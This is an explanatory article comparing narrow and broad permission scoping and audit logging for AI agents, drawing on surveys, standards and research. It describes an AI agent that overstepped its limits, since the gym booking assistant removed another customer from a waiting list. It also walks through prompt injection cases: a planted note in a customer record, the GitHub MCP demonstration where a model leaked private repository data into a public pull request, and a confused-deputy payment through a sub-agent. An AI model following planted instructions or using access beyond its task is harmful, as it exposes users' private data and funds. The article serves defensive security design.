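# Permission scoping and audit logging for AI agents: many narrow accounts or fewer broad ones

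## How AI agents get access to systems, and what the logs record

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, chase invoices, write code and watch networks for intruders. Most of this work happens inside systems that predate the agents, such as databases, mailboxes, code repositories and cloud platforms. To get into them, an agent needs an account and a secret that unlocks it, as any person or program does. Permission scoping means deciding what each account may do. Audit logging means recording what happened in enough detail that someone can later work out who acted and on whose authority.

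Permission scoping and audit logging both depend on the account. Security engineers use the word "principal" for any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". The number of accounts a company gives its agents therefore affects how finely it can divide permissions and how precisely it can use its logs to trace a problem to the agent responsible.

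### The path of one request

A hypothetical company has 20 AI agents and 12 systems. One agent works for the accounts department and uses three of the systems: billing, the customer database and mail. A clerk types an instruction to send a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than 30 days late.

That sentence mentions no system or operation. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for identity protocols), contrasts it with a button press in ordinary software, which is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent has to infer the limits of its task from loose text, a scanned invoice, or a forwarded email thread. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call the part of the user's authority that passes to the agent a grant, and note that the plan is often incomplete when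 the user makes the grant. The agent may find out which records it needs only after it has read some others.

Next the model chooses a tool call. A tool is a function the model can invoke, often a thin wrapper around an API (the set of requests a system accepts from other programs). The model gets a description of each tool and its inputs, and it produces a tool's name and the values to fill in, here something like "list invoices due before 1 September". The program around the model runs the call and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes this loop, which may repeat many times before the user gets an answer. Many tools now sit behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models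 to outside tools and data. MCP's first design had no authentication, according to South, and its developers added it later.

An agent can try to call any tool on its list, but whether the call succeeds depends on the credential, which is the secret, key or token that lets its holder use an account's permissions. A credential's scope is the set of permissions it carries. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) names API keys and OAuth as the two usual mechanisms for granting access. An API key is a long string that typically works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives a token instead, usually with a stated scope and an expiry time.

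The model doesn't need access to any of this. Either the tool's code or a broker can attach the credential. A broker is a trusted component that sits between the agent and the systems, holds the credentials and checks each request. With MCP, the agent proves its identity to an MCP server, which then has to prove its own right to call the billing system. South points out that MCP has not fully standardized this second step, so companies often build their own. The billing system receives only the information the server passes on, however carefully the server identified the agent.

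The billing system now checks whose credential this is (authentication) and whether that principal may do what was requested (authorization). A permission, in the narrow sense, is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading invoices or sending mail from a particular address. South recommends having one component intercept the request and a separate one return "permit" or "deny" according to a central policy, so that each application does not need its own rules.

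These checks can be quite shallow. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a network policy that lets an agent reach the payments API does not determine which payments it may make. Each check also covers only its own boundary. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it. In the reminder job, the billing system approves reading invoices and the mail system approves sending mail, but unless someone has built a further check, nothing verifies that these invoice details should go to this recipient.

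If the answer is "permit", the system carries out the operation and writes an entry in its audit log. Nearly every entry includes an account name, which the system takes from the credential. If the agent used the clerk's token, the clerk's name appears in the log. South reports that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own action. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents can act without a person's approval at 70% of organizations, while only 49% are able to audit everything their agents do.

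### Least privilege and prompt injection

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the classic source for the principle of least privilege, under which a principal should hold only the permissions its work requires. The risks with ordinary programs are bugs and stolen passwords. Agents add the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them.

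Suppose a late payer adds a note to their own customer record that says to email the full customer list to a certain address. The agent opens the record to find a contact name, treats the note as an instruction and sends the list. Every check passes because the credential is genuine and the account is allowed to read customer records and send mail. Zhou and Zhang attribute this weakness to agents choosing their next action from a single stretch of text that mixes instructions with whatever they have just read, whereas conventional distributed systems separate control logic from untrusted data. They argue that retrieved text may inform a decision but should not gain authority merely by entering the agent's context.

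Booth and colleagues ask separately how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage once it has happened. Least privilege doesn't stop the note from fooling the model, but it helps limit the damage. If the accounts agent could email only addresses already on file as customer contacts, the list would stay inside the company unless the attacker's address was also on file.

Exposure means the systems and operations that an attacker or a misbehaving agent could reach through a given credential or agent. Effective authority means everything an agent can cause to happen at a given moment through all the credentials and tools within its reach. A company can reduce one without changing the other. For example, if the accounts agent has three narrow credentials instead of one that opens all three systems, a thief who steals one credential gets into only one system. But the agent can still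 use all three, so if it follows a planted note, it can do everything it could do before.

### Whose account the agent uses

Agents today use one of three kinds of identity. Some have a workload identity, which belongs to a running program and which the surrounding infrastructure can confirm. South's example is SPIFFE, a framework that issues programs short-lived identity documents and renews them automatically, so there is no permanent key to copy. If the accounts agent has its own workload identity, the billing log identifies that agent.

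Other agents use a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts are one kind of non-human identity, a class that also includes API keys, tokens and the agents' own identities. Sharing is an old practice, and Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals may use. The log then identifies only the group. The security vendor SpyCloud warns, in findings reported in ExecutiveBiz's *SpyCloud* (2026), that an exposed service account can remain usable for months because the routines that catch a compromised employee (offboarding, forced password changes, multifactor prompts) do not apply to it.

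The remaining agents use a person's account. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes how this happens, using data that the vendor Nudge Security collected in its customers' environments. An employee builds an agent inside a project tracker or a sales system, and the agent runs on that employee's OAuth grant or API key. A sales manager's agent can reach whatever the manager can reach, and it may keep that access after the manager changes roles. Among organizations with any agents, the median had seven. The logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* warns that anyone reading them later cannot tell the agent's actions from the person's.

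Borrowing a user's account seems most natural when the user has just asked the agent for something. AWS's customer guidance, *Agent identity and permission management*, separates agents that act for a user from agents triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. If the reminder job runs by itself every Monday, it is hard to say whose account it should borrow. Even when there is a user, AWS advises against letting the agent take over the user's role, which gives it the user's full permissions for the session. The alternative is delegated access, in which the agent acts on behalf of a named user and within that user's rights but keeps its own identity.

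The fullest breakdown of how common these arrangements are comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, which surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and published the results in March (Baron, 2026). Aembit, a company that sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. When asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, 43% chose a shared or generic service account, and 31% chose a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure.

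The press coverage tends to leave out the 36% who chose "its own dedicated identity". The shares add up to 174%, so respondents evidently gave more than one answer, and the figures count organizations, not agents. The 52% for workload identities doesn't show that each agent has its own identity, because that was a separate answer and a workload identity can belong to an application in which several agents run.

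Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives the survey's best-known figure, 68%, but omits a qualifier. In the full report, 32% of organizations can distinguish agent actions from human ones "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including any who would have answered "fairly clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though most of them agreed only somewhat. About a third of organizations are therefore confident that they can tell agent and human actions apart, but it is harder to say how many cannot.

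In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). This is professional opinion, and nobody compared the permissions agents held with the permissions they used. But it fits with respondents' answers about how an agent's access is typically determined. Only 18% pointed to the agent's own permissions, while 23% pointed to those of the human making the request and 11% to a shared or generic account.

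All these numbers are rough. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of six or seven points either way, and an online survey of professionals is unlikely to be random. The answers also seem inconsistent, because 18% reported no use of agents but only 15% reported none in production, a group that should include every company without agents.

Other vendors' surveys show a broadly similar pattern. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), which covers 900 technology leaders in the US and UK, reports that 17% of organizations give each agent its own identity, about half of Baron's 36%. The word "each" may explain much of the gap, since a company that has done this for only some of its agents could count toward Baron's figure but not Gravitee's. @IT's *なぜ経営陣に危機感が伝わらない？* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports a survey of 306 security chiefs by the identity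 vendor Okta, in which a quarter treat agents like human identities and 21% manage them through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. These companies all sell products for the problem they measure. Still, it seems safe to say that shared and borrowed accounts are common.

### Counting the accounts

Suppose the invented company wants to do better. Each of its 20 agents needs 3 of the 12 systems and does 5 types of task, each of which uses all 3 systems. For the accounts agent, the task types might be reminders, billing queries, address corrections, credit notes and month-end statements. The number of accounts depends on what gets its own account.

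| One account for | Accounts | What one account needs to reach |
|---|---|---|
| All agents together | 1 | Everything any agent does, on all 12 systems |
| Each agent | 20 | One agent's 3 systems, for all 5 task types |
| Each agent and system | 20 × 3 = 60 | 1 system, for all 5 of one agent's task types |
| Each agent, system and task type | 20 × 3 × 5 = 300 | 1 system, for 1 task type |

(The table assumes that the agents between them use all 12 systems, and that one account can work on several systems, as it can when they share a sign-on service.)

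The log's detail depends on the number of accounts. If 20 agents share one account, the entry for a misdirected email could refer to any of them. With 20 accounts, the entry identifies the agent, and with 300 it also identifies the type of task. None of the four arrangements records which clerk asked for the reminders, so even with the narrowest accounts, the log doesn't fully show on whose authority the agent acted.

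The right-hand column shows the permissions each account needs, but whoever sets up the account decides which ones it gets. An administrator could create 300 accounts and give each one full rights on its system. The number of accounts, the breadth of their permissions and how long those permissions last are separate choices. Standing access means an account holds its permissions all the time, whether or not the current task uses them. Just-in-time access means the system grants permissions when they are needed, and they expire automatically. For example, the company could keep 20 accounts and leave them all without permissions until a task begins.

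Organizations can easily neglect how long an agent keeps its access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by the vendor Delinea in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Such an organization may scope every permission correctly and still leave them all active after the session ends.

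AWS's maturity levels for agent identity show that a company can give each agent its own role well before it has narrowed permissions or shortened the life of credentials. A company at the lowest level has shared keys, broad permissions and long-lived credentials. At the second level every agent has its own role, but AWS notes that permissions commonly drift away from what the agents need. The third level adds short-lived credentials, and the fourth adds just-in-time elevation for the most powerful operations.

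People who favor many narrow accounts would create one for each agent and system, or even for each task type, so that a stolen credential gives access to little and the account name in the log helps narrow down what happened. People who favor fewer, broader accounts doubt that anyone can list an agent's permissions in advance or manage hundreds of accounts properly, and would rather secure a small number well. Others would give each agent one lasting identity and grant it narrow permissions that expire when the task ends.

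## The case for many narrowly scoped accounts

Supporters of narrow accounts assume that an agent will sooner or later try something it shouldn't, and they want the attempt to fail. The surest way to ensure that is never to grant the permission. An attacker may plant a note that leads a billing agent to try to cancel a customer's debt, but if the agent's account has no permission to issue credit notes, the billing system will reject the attempt. The note can't change this, because the check depends on the account's permissions and not on the model.

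Training a model to resist such notes gives weaker assurance. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) accept that training makes models propose unauthorized actions less often. But training doesn't rule those proposals out, so they argue that a system should treat the model's output as a request to check, never as a decision.

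Insiders can exploit broad permissions too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the invented example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in a device's file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and, while it's at it, clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee has no such rights. An account that could write only where patches go would have installed the patch and failed to delete the logs. (Patches can touch many places, so that boundary is harder to draw than it sounds.)

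An agent can cause harm that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report from August about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the change. The agency treats this as an agent finding a shortcut to its goal. It also looks like a permissions problem, since one customer's assistant does not need permission to remove other customers.

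Separate accounts also make it easier to stop one agent. If 20 agents share a key and one misbehaves, canceling the key stops all 20, which a company may hesitate to do during the working day. If each agent has its own account, the company can cancel one and leave the other 19 running. If each agent has a separate account for each system, the company can suspend only the accounting agent's mail account, so that the agent can still read invoices in the billing system but can't send anything while someone investigates. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping "suspended" and "retired" as separate states, so that administrators can stop an identity without losing its audit records.

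Narrow accounts can separate reading from writing, and platforms already sort operations in roughly this way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that GitHub's repository roles run from Read up to Admin and that AWS labels every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. The reminder job never changes an invoice, so its billing account can be read-only. A hijacked run then can't mark a debt as paid, though it could still leak the data it reads.

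An account with one purpose makes odd behavior easier to spot. If an account exists only to read overdue invoices on Mondays, a request for supplier contracts on a Thursday night stands out. An account that covers five types of task has a much wider range of normal behavior, so an intruder's requests can more easily pass as routine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic alerts based on behavioral baselines, but they don't measure how much narrow accounts improve detection. They also note that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, so even a single-purpose account will probably set off some false alarms.

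### The GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues consider a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a service where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. The user connects it through an MCP server and gives it a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work on all of the user's repositories. The user then asks it to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository.

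The gap is wider than "two tools out of 40" suggests. In the paper's worked example the user has 50 repositories, which makes about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the job needs two of them. (The count is rough, since some tools may not act on a particular repository.)

Excess permissions on this scale seem to be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 academic study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. Those figures describe ordinary software, but the paper also cites a test of 11 AI agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked in more than 30% of cases. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to leave unneeded permissions unused.

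Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what an attacker can do with excess permissions. The security company's researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Posing as an attacker, they filed an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. They wrote that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a new passage about the author, drawn from the README files in all of the author's repositories.

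Then the researchers, acting as the user, asked Claude 4 Opus through the Claude Desktop app to look at the open issues. The model followed the instructions in the planted issue. It opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of the user's private projects.

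The researchers demonstrated this attack on their own account, and no real user lost data. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see the private repositories because it worked on the user's account. The attack didn't rely on a bug in the MCP server.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which might have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were presumably correct, but someone who says yes that often is unlikely to catch the rare request they should refuse.

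GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and operations. If the user had issued one with read access to only the Pacman repository, the model would still have read the planted issue and might still have tried to follow its instructions. But it would have failed to open a private repository, because the token didn't cover it, and failed to create the pull request, because the token didn't allow writing. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such a token would have prevented the attack.

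Either restriction alone would have stopped this attack. Willison's blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which shares its title with the original report, describes the attack as a combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Permissions can block access to the private data or remove the way to send it out, but they can't remove the malicious instructions, because the agent's job is to read issues written by strangers. Blocking access to the private data is safer, because an agent often has several ways to send data out, and a GitHub token controls only the ones on GitHub.

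The difficulty comes with the user's next request, which Parkinson and colleagues suppose is to fix a failing build. That requires writing code, and the request after that may concern another repository. Invariant Labs also advises limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but complains that token permissions are often too rigid. It instead promotes its own product, using a rule that blocks an agent from accessing a second repository in the same session. That rule would have stopped this attack even with the classic token.

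Supporters of narrow accounts would issue another token for the next job. If each of 50 repositories has one token for reading and one for writing, someone has to maintain 100 tokens. An agent that holds all 100 at once has nearly as much authority as it had with the classic token.

### Five levels of narrowing

A fine-grained token limits which repositories an agent can use and what it can do in them. Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels, but tokens cover only some of them. The table applies each level to the reminder job.

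| Level | What the company limits | Example from the reminder job |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the model can see | Invoice search, customer lookup and mail, but no credit notes |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool the model has picked | No mail until the agent has found an overdue invoice |
| Argument | The values in the call, such as a recipient, file path or amount | Mail only to the address on file for that customer |
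| Data | How much of the result goes back to the model | Name, amount and due date, without bank details |
| Delegation | The rights that a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that drafts the wording can't send mail |

Account permissions work well for limiting which operations an agent may perform on which system, and sometimes on which object, as with GitHub's fine-grained tokens. They are much worse at limiting recipients or purposes. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth scope such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient or the task. Even if the company created all 300 narrow accounts, the reminder job's mail account could still write to a stranger unless someone restricted its recipients in the mail tool, a broker or the mail system's own rules. Removing bank details from a result also usually takes code in the tool or the broker.

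Hiding tools is probably the easiest of these measures, but it doesn't change what the token permits. Suppose the GitHub user hides every tool except the two that read issues but keeps the classic token. With no tool for opening a pull request, the model can't publish anything that way, but it can still read the issues in every private repository. If the agent can also run its own code and find the token, it can call GitHub directly and bypass the tool list. A fine-grained token avoids both problems because GitHub checks it on every request, whether or not the request comes through a tool.

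Narrow scoping matters when one agent delegates parts of its task to others. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without telling it that the job is read-only. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The payment would have failed if the sub-agent had received only the right to read invoices.

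Some token formats let an agent give its sub-agent a weaker copy of its own token. The holder of a macaroon, for example, can add restrictions before passing it on, such as a time limit, a single task or a maximum number of uses. Surapani and colleagues caution that this works only if the system that receives the token can interpret the restrictions.

None of this controls what an agent can infer by combining facts it is allowed to read. An assistant with access to a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list may infer a relationship that none of them reveals on its own. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

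### Who recommends narrow scope

Government agencies, industry bodies and an international group of researchers now recommend narrow permissions for agents. Some also want a distinct identity for each agent, but none explicitly asks for a separate account for each system or type of task.

The six national cyber agencies make this case most emphatically. In guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1, they tell organizations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to restrict privileges to the "narrowest possible level".

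The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent. For convenience, an organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alarm because the log shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions. If the tool had used its own narrow credential, the attacker would have inherited only the privileges attached to that credential.

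The guidance also asks developers to give each agent at least one account of its own, making it "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. Developers should also keep a register of agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organizations share among several agents or never change. They also recommend separate agents for different functions, which could add many more accounts. The company with 20 agents would need 20 accounts, or 100 if it split each agent by its 5 types of task.

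The agencies acknowledge that splitting up work can make errors harder to trace. In another of their scenarios, several agents with limited scope share the job of approving payments, and when a payment goes wrong, the fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent was responsible. An appendix advises replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. A company that followed all of this advice would have one identity per agent and short-lived permissions, rather than hundreds of accounts with standing access.

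The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of security risks, has published one list for non-human identities and another for AI agents. Overprivileged identities rank fifth on the first list, and its founders, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, name AI agents among the identities that are often overprivileged. According to DZone's summary of that entry, developers have to give a program enough access to do its work, but too much access lets an attacker who gets the credential do more damage. The entry concerns the breadth of permissions and would apply equally to a company with one account or 300.

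Two lower entries on the same list do favor separate accounts. The ninth is reuse, in which teams repurpose an identity, and the tenth is human use, in which developers do manual work through an account meant for a program (The Hacker News, 2025). If someone then abuses the key, it is hard to tell who is accountable. The order suggests that OWASP considers excessive permissions a more serious problem than shared accounts.

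The stronger case for separate identities comes from OWASP's list for agents, whose third entry covers identity and privilege abuse. According to *OWASP ASI03*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, true least privilege is impossible for an agent without a distinct, governed identity. If the accounts agent uses the clerk's account, for example, the company can't remove a permission from the agent without also removing it from the clerk. Another risk in the entry is that a powerful agent hands its full access to a sub-agent with a narrow job.

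The same list introduces a principle called "least agency". Aikido, another security vendor, summarizes it as saying that organizations should give agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Limiting an agent's autonomy is different from limiting its permissions. For example, a company could reduce the accounts agent's autonomy by requiring a clerk to approve each batch of reminders, without changing the agent's permissions.

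The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the hardest to reconcile with many permanent accounts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing agents makes least privilege its first principle and advises developers to "scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity". Permissions should change as the task evolves, and an agent that needs more should need explicit authorization to get them. A billing account with fixed rights doesn't meet that standard, however narrow the rights are, because it keeps them between tasks.

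Under the report's second principle, each agent should still have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. Bengio and colleagues therefore separate two things that a conventional account combines, the identity that shows who acted and the permissions that are granted for a task and end with it.

They also collect advice from governments, most of which concerns permissions rather than the number of accounts. A draft from Singapore's cybersecurity agency asks organizations to tailor privileges to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells organizations to enforce least privilege and keep agents from using administrator rights. Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, but say it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

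This agreement is meaningful, but it reflects expert opinion about good practice, and much of it extends a principle from 1975 to a new kind of software. Separate accounts are also not always practical. Bengio and colleagues report that some systems now create, copy and destroy task-specific agents too quickly to give each one a lasting credential.

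## The case for fewer, broader accounts

Hardly anyone argues in print that AI agents should have broad permissions. Some companies grant them anyway, and many of those companies admit that this adds risk. In a survey by CyberArk (2026), which sells access management, 91% of organizations said that at least half of their privileged access is always on, though this figure covers all privileged access, not just that of agents. The reasoning for broad access comes partly from an older debate about security for people, and partly from engineers explaining why their agents kept getting stuck.

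### Lampson's argument for coarser controls

The closest thing to a defense of broader accounts on principle is a talk that Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gave several times from 2012 on. Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, argues that computer security depends on access control and that access control has failed. He says burglars stay out of his house because they fear jail, and the financial system is secure mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. He would keep access control but make it much coarser, "and therefore both more reliable and less intrusive", and rely most on authentication and auditing. On the page for Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, he says the basic problem with access control is that its job is to deny access.

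Coarser controls might be more reliable because they are simpler to set up. Lampson's older paper *Computer Security in the Real World* observes that security is so complicated to set up "that it's hardly ever done right", and calls simpler setup the most important step toward improving it. An administrator who has to configure 300 accounts will probably get some wrong, and may never find out which.

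This was not a popular view. The audience at the 2012 talk listened "with a fair degree of astonishment", according to a blog report also titled *Retroactive Security* (2012).

Lampson was talking about people, and his argument is somewhat weaker for agents. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent "has no fear of audit". A company can discipline the employee who deployed the agent, but it may never find the outsider who planted the instructions. Some damage also can't be undone. The accounts department can reverse a mistaken credit note, but revoking access doesn't recall information that has already reached someone, as Zhou and Zhang observe. Lampson's argument therefore seems strongest for changes a company can reverse and weakest for confidential data.

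### Work that nobody can list beforehand

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares agents with phone apps. An Android app has a fixed set of tasks, so by install time its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check the code to see whether each is necessary. With an agent, the right list is "only known once the task is specified". The paper concludes that systems should predict a policy for each task. People who favor broad accounts conclude instead that any account set up in advance will be too narrow for some tasks, and that it's better to grant too much access than too little.

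Suppose that, in the reminder job at the company with 20 agents, one late payer has written to say that the goods never arrived. A sensible clerk would check the delivery records, and perhaps the payment terms in the contract, before sending a reminder. Neither is in the three systems that the accounts agent can use, so with a narrow account it has to stop and ask someone, or send a reminder that it has reason to think is wrong.

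An account that covers almost every step can still interrupt many long jobs, because rare refusals add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job takes 20 steps and the account has a 98% chance of covering each one. If the chances are independent, the job finishes without a refusal only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

Rubric Labs, a company that uses coding agents, illustrates the same problem with the task of writing and deploying a webhook handler (code that responds to messages from another service). The agent writes the handler, then waits for a human to share database credentials, then waits again for a deployment token. With full access, it deploys the code, sends a test event and opens a pull request without waiting. Khare and Bichard, writing for the vendor Ona, go further and claim that an agent without access to databases, internal APIs and test systems "will never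 produce production-ready code". They assert this without supporting evidence, and the claim may be too strong.

The best statement of the problem comes from the financial technology company Brex, which runs agents in its own corporate systems. In Brex's *CrabTrap*, its engineers complain that each new capability requires "another hand-tuned API token or surface to audit". They found that existing guardrails were either too restrictive for the agent to do its job or too bespoke to scale. (Whether a system could work out the permissions from the task is a separate matter, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that it's feasible.)

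Some companies have acted on this reasoning. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) describes how Ramp, another financial technology company, gave its agent the same access to the development environment as its engineers. The agent can run tests, query databases and read monitoring dashboards, so it can check whether its code works. Ramp didn't require anyone to use the agent, yet it soon accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in the frontend and backend repositories. This is good evidence that engineers found the agent useful, but it doesn't show how much broad access contributed, since Ramp had no narrower version to compare it with.

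Ramp also restricts its agent, which runs in isolated virtual machines. Linear, which makes project-tracking software, reports that a central team at Ramp decides what agents can access and do. Rubric Labs gives its agents full permissions, but inside a separate organization with its own GitHub, AWS and Google Cloud accounts and no production data. Within that copy, an agent can take any action without reaching a customer. This is probably the safest way to give an agent broad access, but it only suits work that can be done in a copy. It wouldn't suit the accounts agent, which has to write to real customers about their invoices.

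### Pressure to loosen controls

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* shows how common these complaints are. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of whom were using or piloting AI. Of these, 74% said that standing access for non-human identities and AI agents is necessary to meet uptime expectations, and 59% said they lack viable alternatives to it. Ninety percent reported pressure on security teams to loosen access controls for AI-driven automation, although only about one in five called the pressure strong.

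Delinea sells access management, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Its report presents these figures as a warning and recommends getting rid of standing access. The respondents don't seem to like standing access much either, since 73% agreed that it increases risk. At least 47% must believe both that it increases risk and that they need it (73 + 74 − 100).

The 59% figure needs some care, because only 15% of respondents chose a lack of alternatives as the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access. More chose performance or reliability concerns (25%) or the business's expectations for speed (18%). For most respondents, then, the lack of alternatives is at most one obstacle among several. The press release, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity* (Ordman, 2026), also describes the 59% as lacking alternatives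 to standing *privileged* access, a narrower claim than the report's.

A bigger limitation is that standing access can be narrow. The survey also combines agents with ordinary service accounts, many of which support software that has to run continuously. It is decent evidence that companies struggle to make permissions temporary, but only indirect evidence that they need to make them broad.

In the same survey, fewer than one in three organizations said they consistently enforce their security requirements when these slow work down. About a quarter grant exceptions case by case, another quarter switch controls off temporarily or grant standing privileges, and 11% see employees bypass the controls with unapproved tools. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance leads people to run agents covertly, on borrowed or shared keys that nobody has registered.

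This gives supporters of broad accounts a practical argument, because a broad account that the security team knows about may be safer than a narrow one that employees evade. Surapani and colleagues instead propose making registration easy and issuing narrow credentials with so little effort that nobody bothers to go around the system. Gerald Auger, a security consultant on Delinea's expert panel, doubts that most companies are ready for this. He thinks credentials that expire automatically are realistic only for organizations, such as financial firms, that have a whole team for managing identities, and says he would "count it as a win" if others had a list of their standing access.

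### More accounts, more credentials to lose

Every account also has a credential that someone can leak, forget or misconfigure. Suppose each credential at the company has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 accounts, one per agent, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 60 accounts, one for each agent on each system, it rises to about 45%.

Replacing 60 credentials that each open one system with 20 that each open three makes leaks less frequent, but each leak exposes more systems. If each credential has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the expected number of systems opened by leaked credentials is 0.6 a year either way (20 × 1% × 3, or 60 × 1% × 1), so the lower number of leaks is not enough reason to prefer fewer accounts.

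A company is better off with fewer accounts if it protects each one more carefully. If closer attention halves the leak rate for the 20 accounts, the expected total drops to 0.3. This is plausible because nobody can pay close attention to hundreds of accounts. Sophos (2026), another vendor, reports that only 34% of organizations regularly audit or rotate their service accounts and other non-human identities. Splitting access across accounts also helps less if an agent keeps its three keys in one file, because a thief who finds the file gets all three.

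But having fewer accounts doesn't guarantee that anyone watches them. In Delinea's survey, 82% of organizations were very confident that they could find the non-human identities with access to production systems, but fewer than a third checked those identities' use or access patterns in real time, and 80% could not always work out why one had taken a privileged action. If a company replaces 60 accounts with 20 broader ones and watches them no more closely, a leak of any one account does more damage.

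### Putting a broker in front of the account

The strongest technical version of this position keeps the broad account but gives its credential to a broker, so the agent never holds it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that an audit of the agents found credentials in shell startup files, in workspace settings files, and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls broadly scoped secrets that an agent can copy elsewhere "the worst kind" of credential.

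In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agents, code written by its model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by planting text that led Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls narrower tokens "an obvious mitigation", but says they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic instead moved the credentials where that code couldn't reach them, but it didn't make them broad, and each code repository still has its own token.

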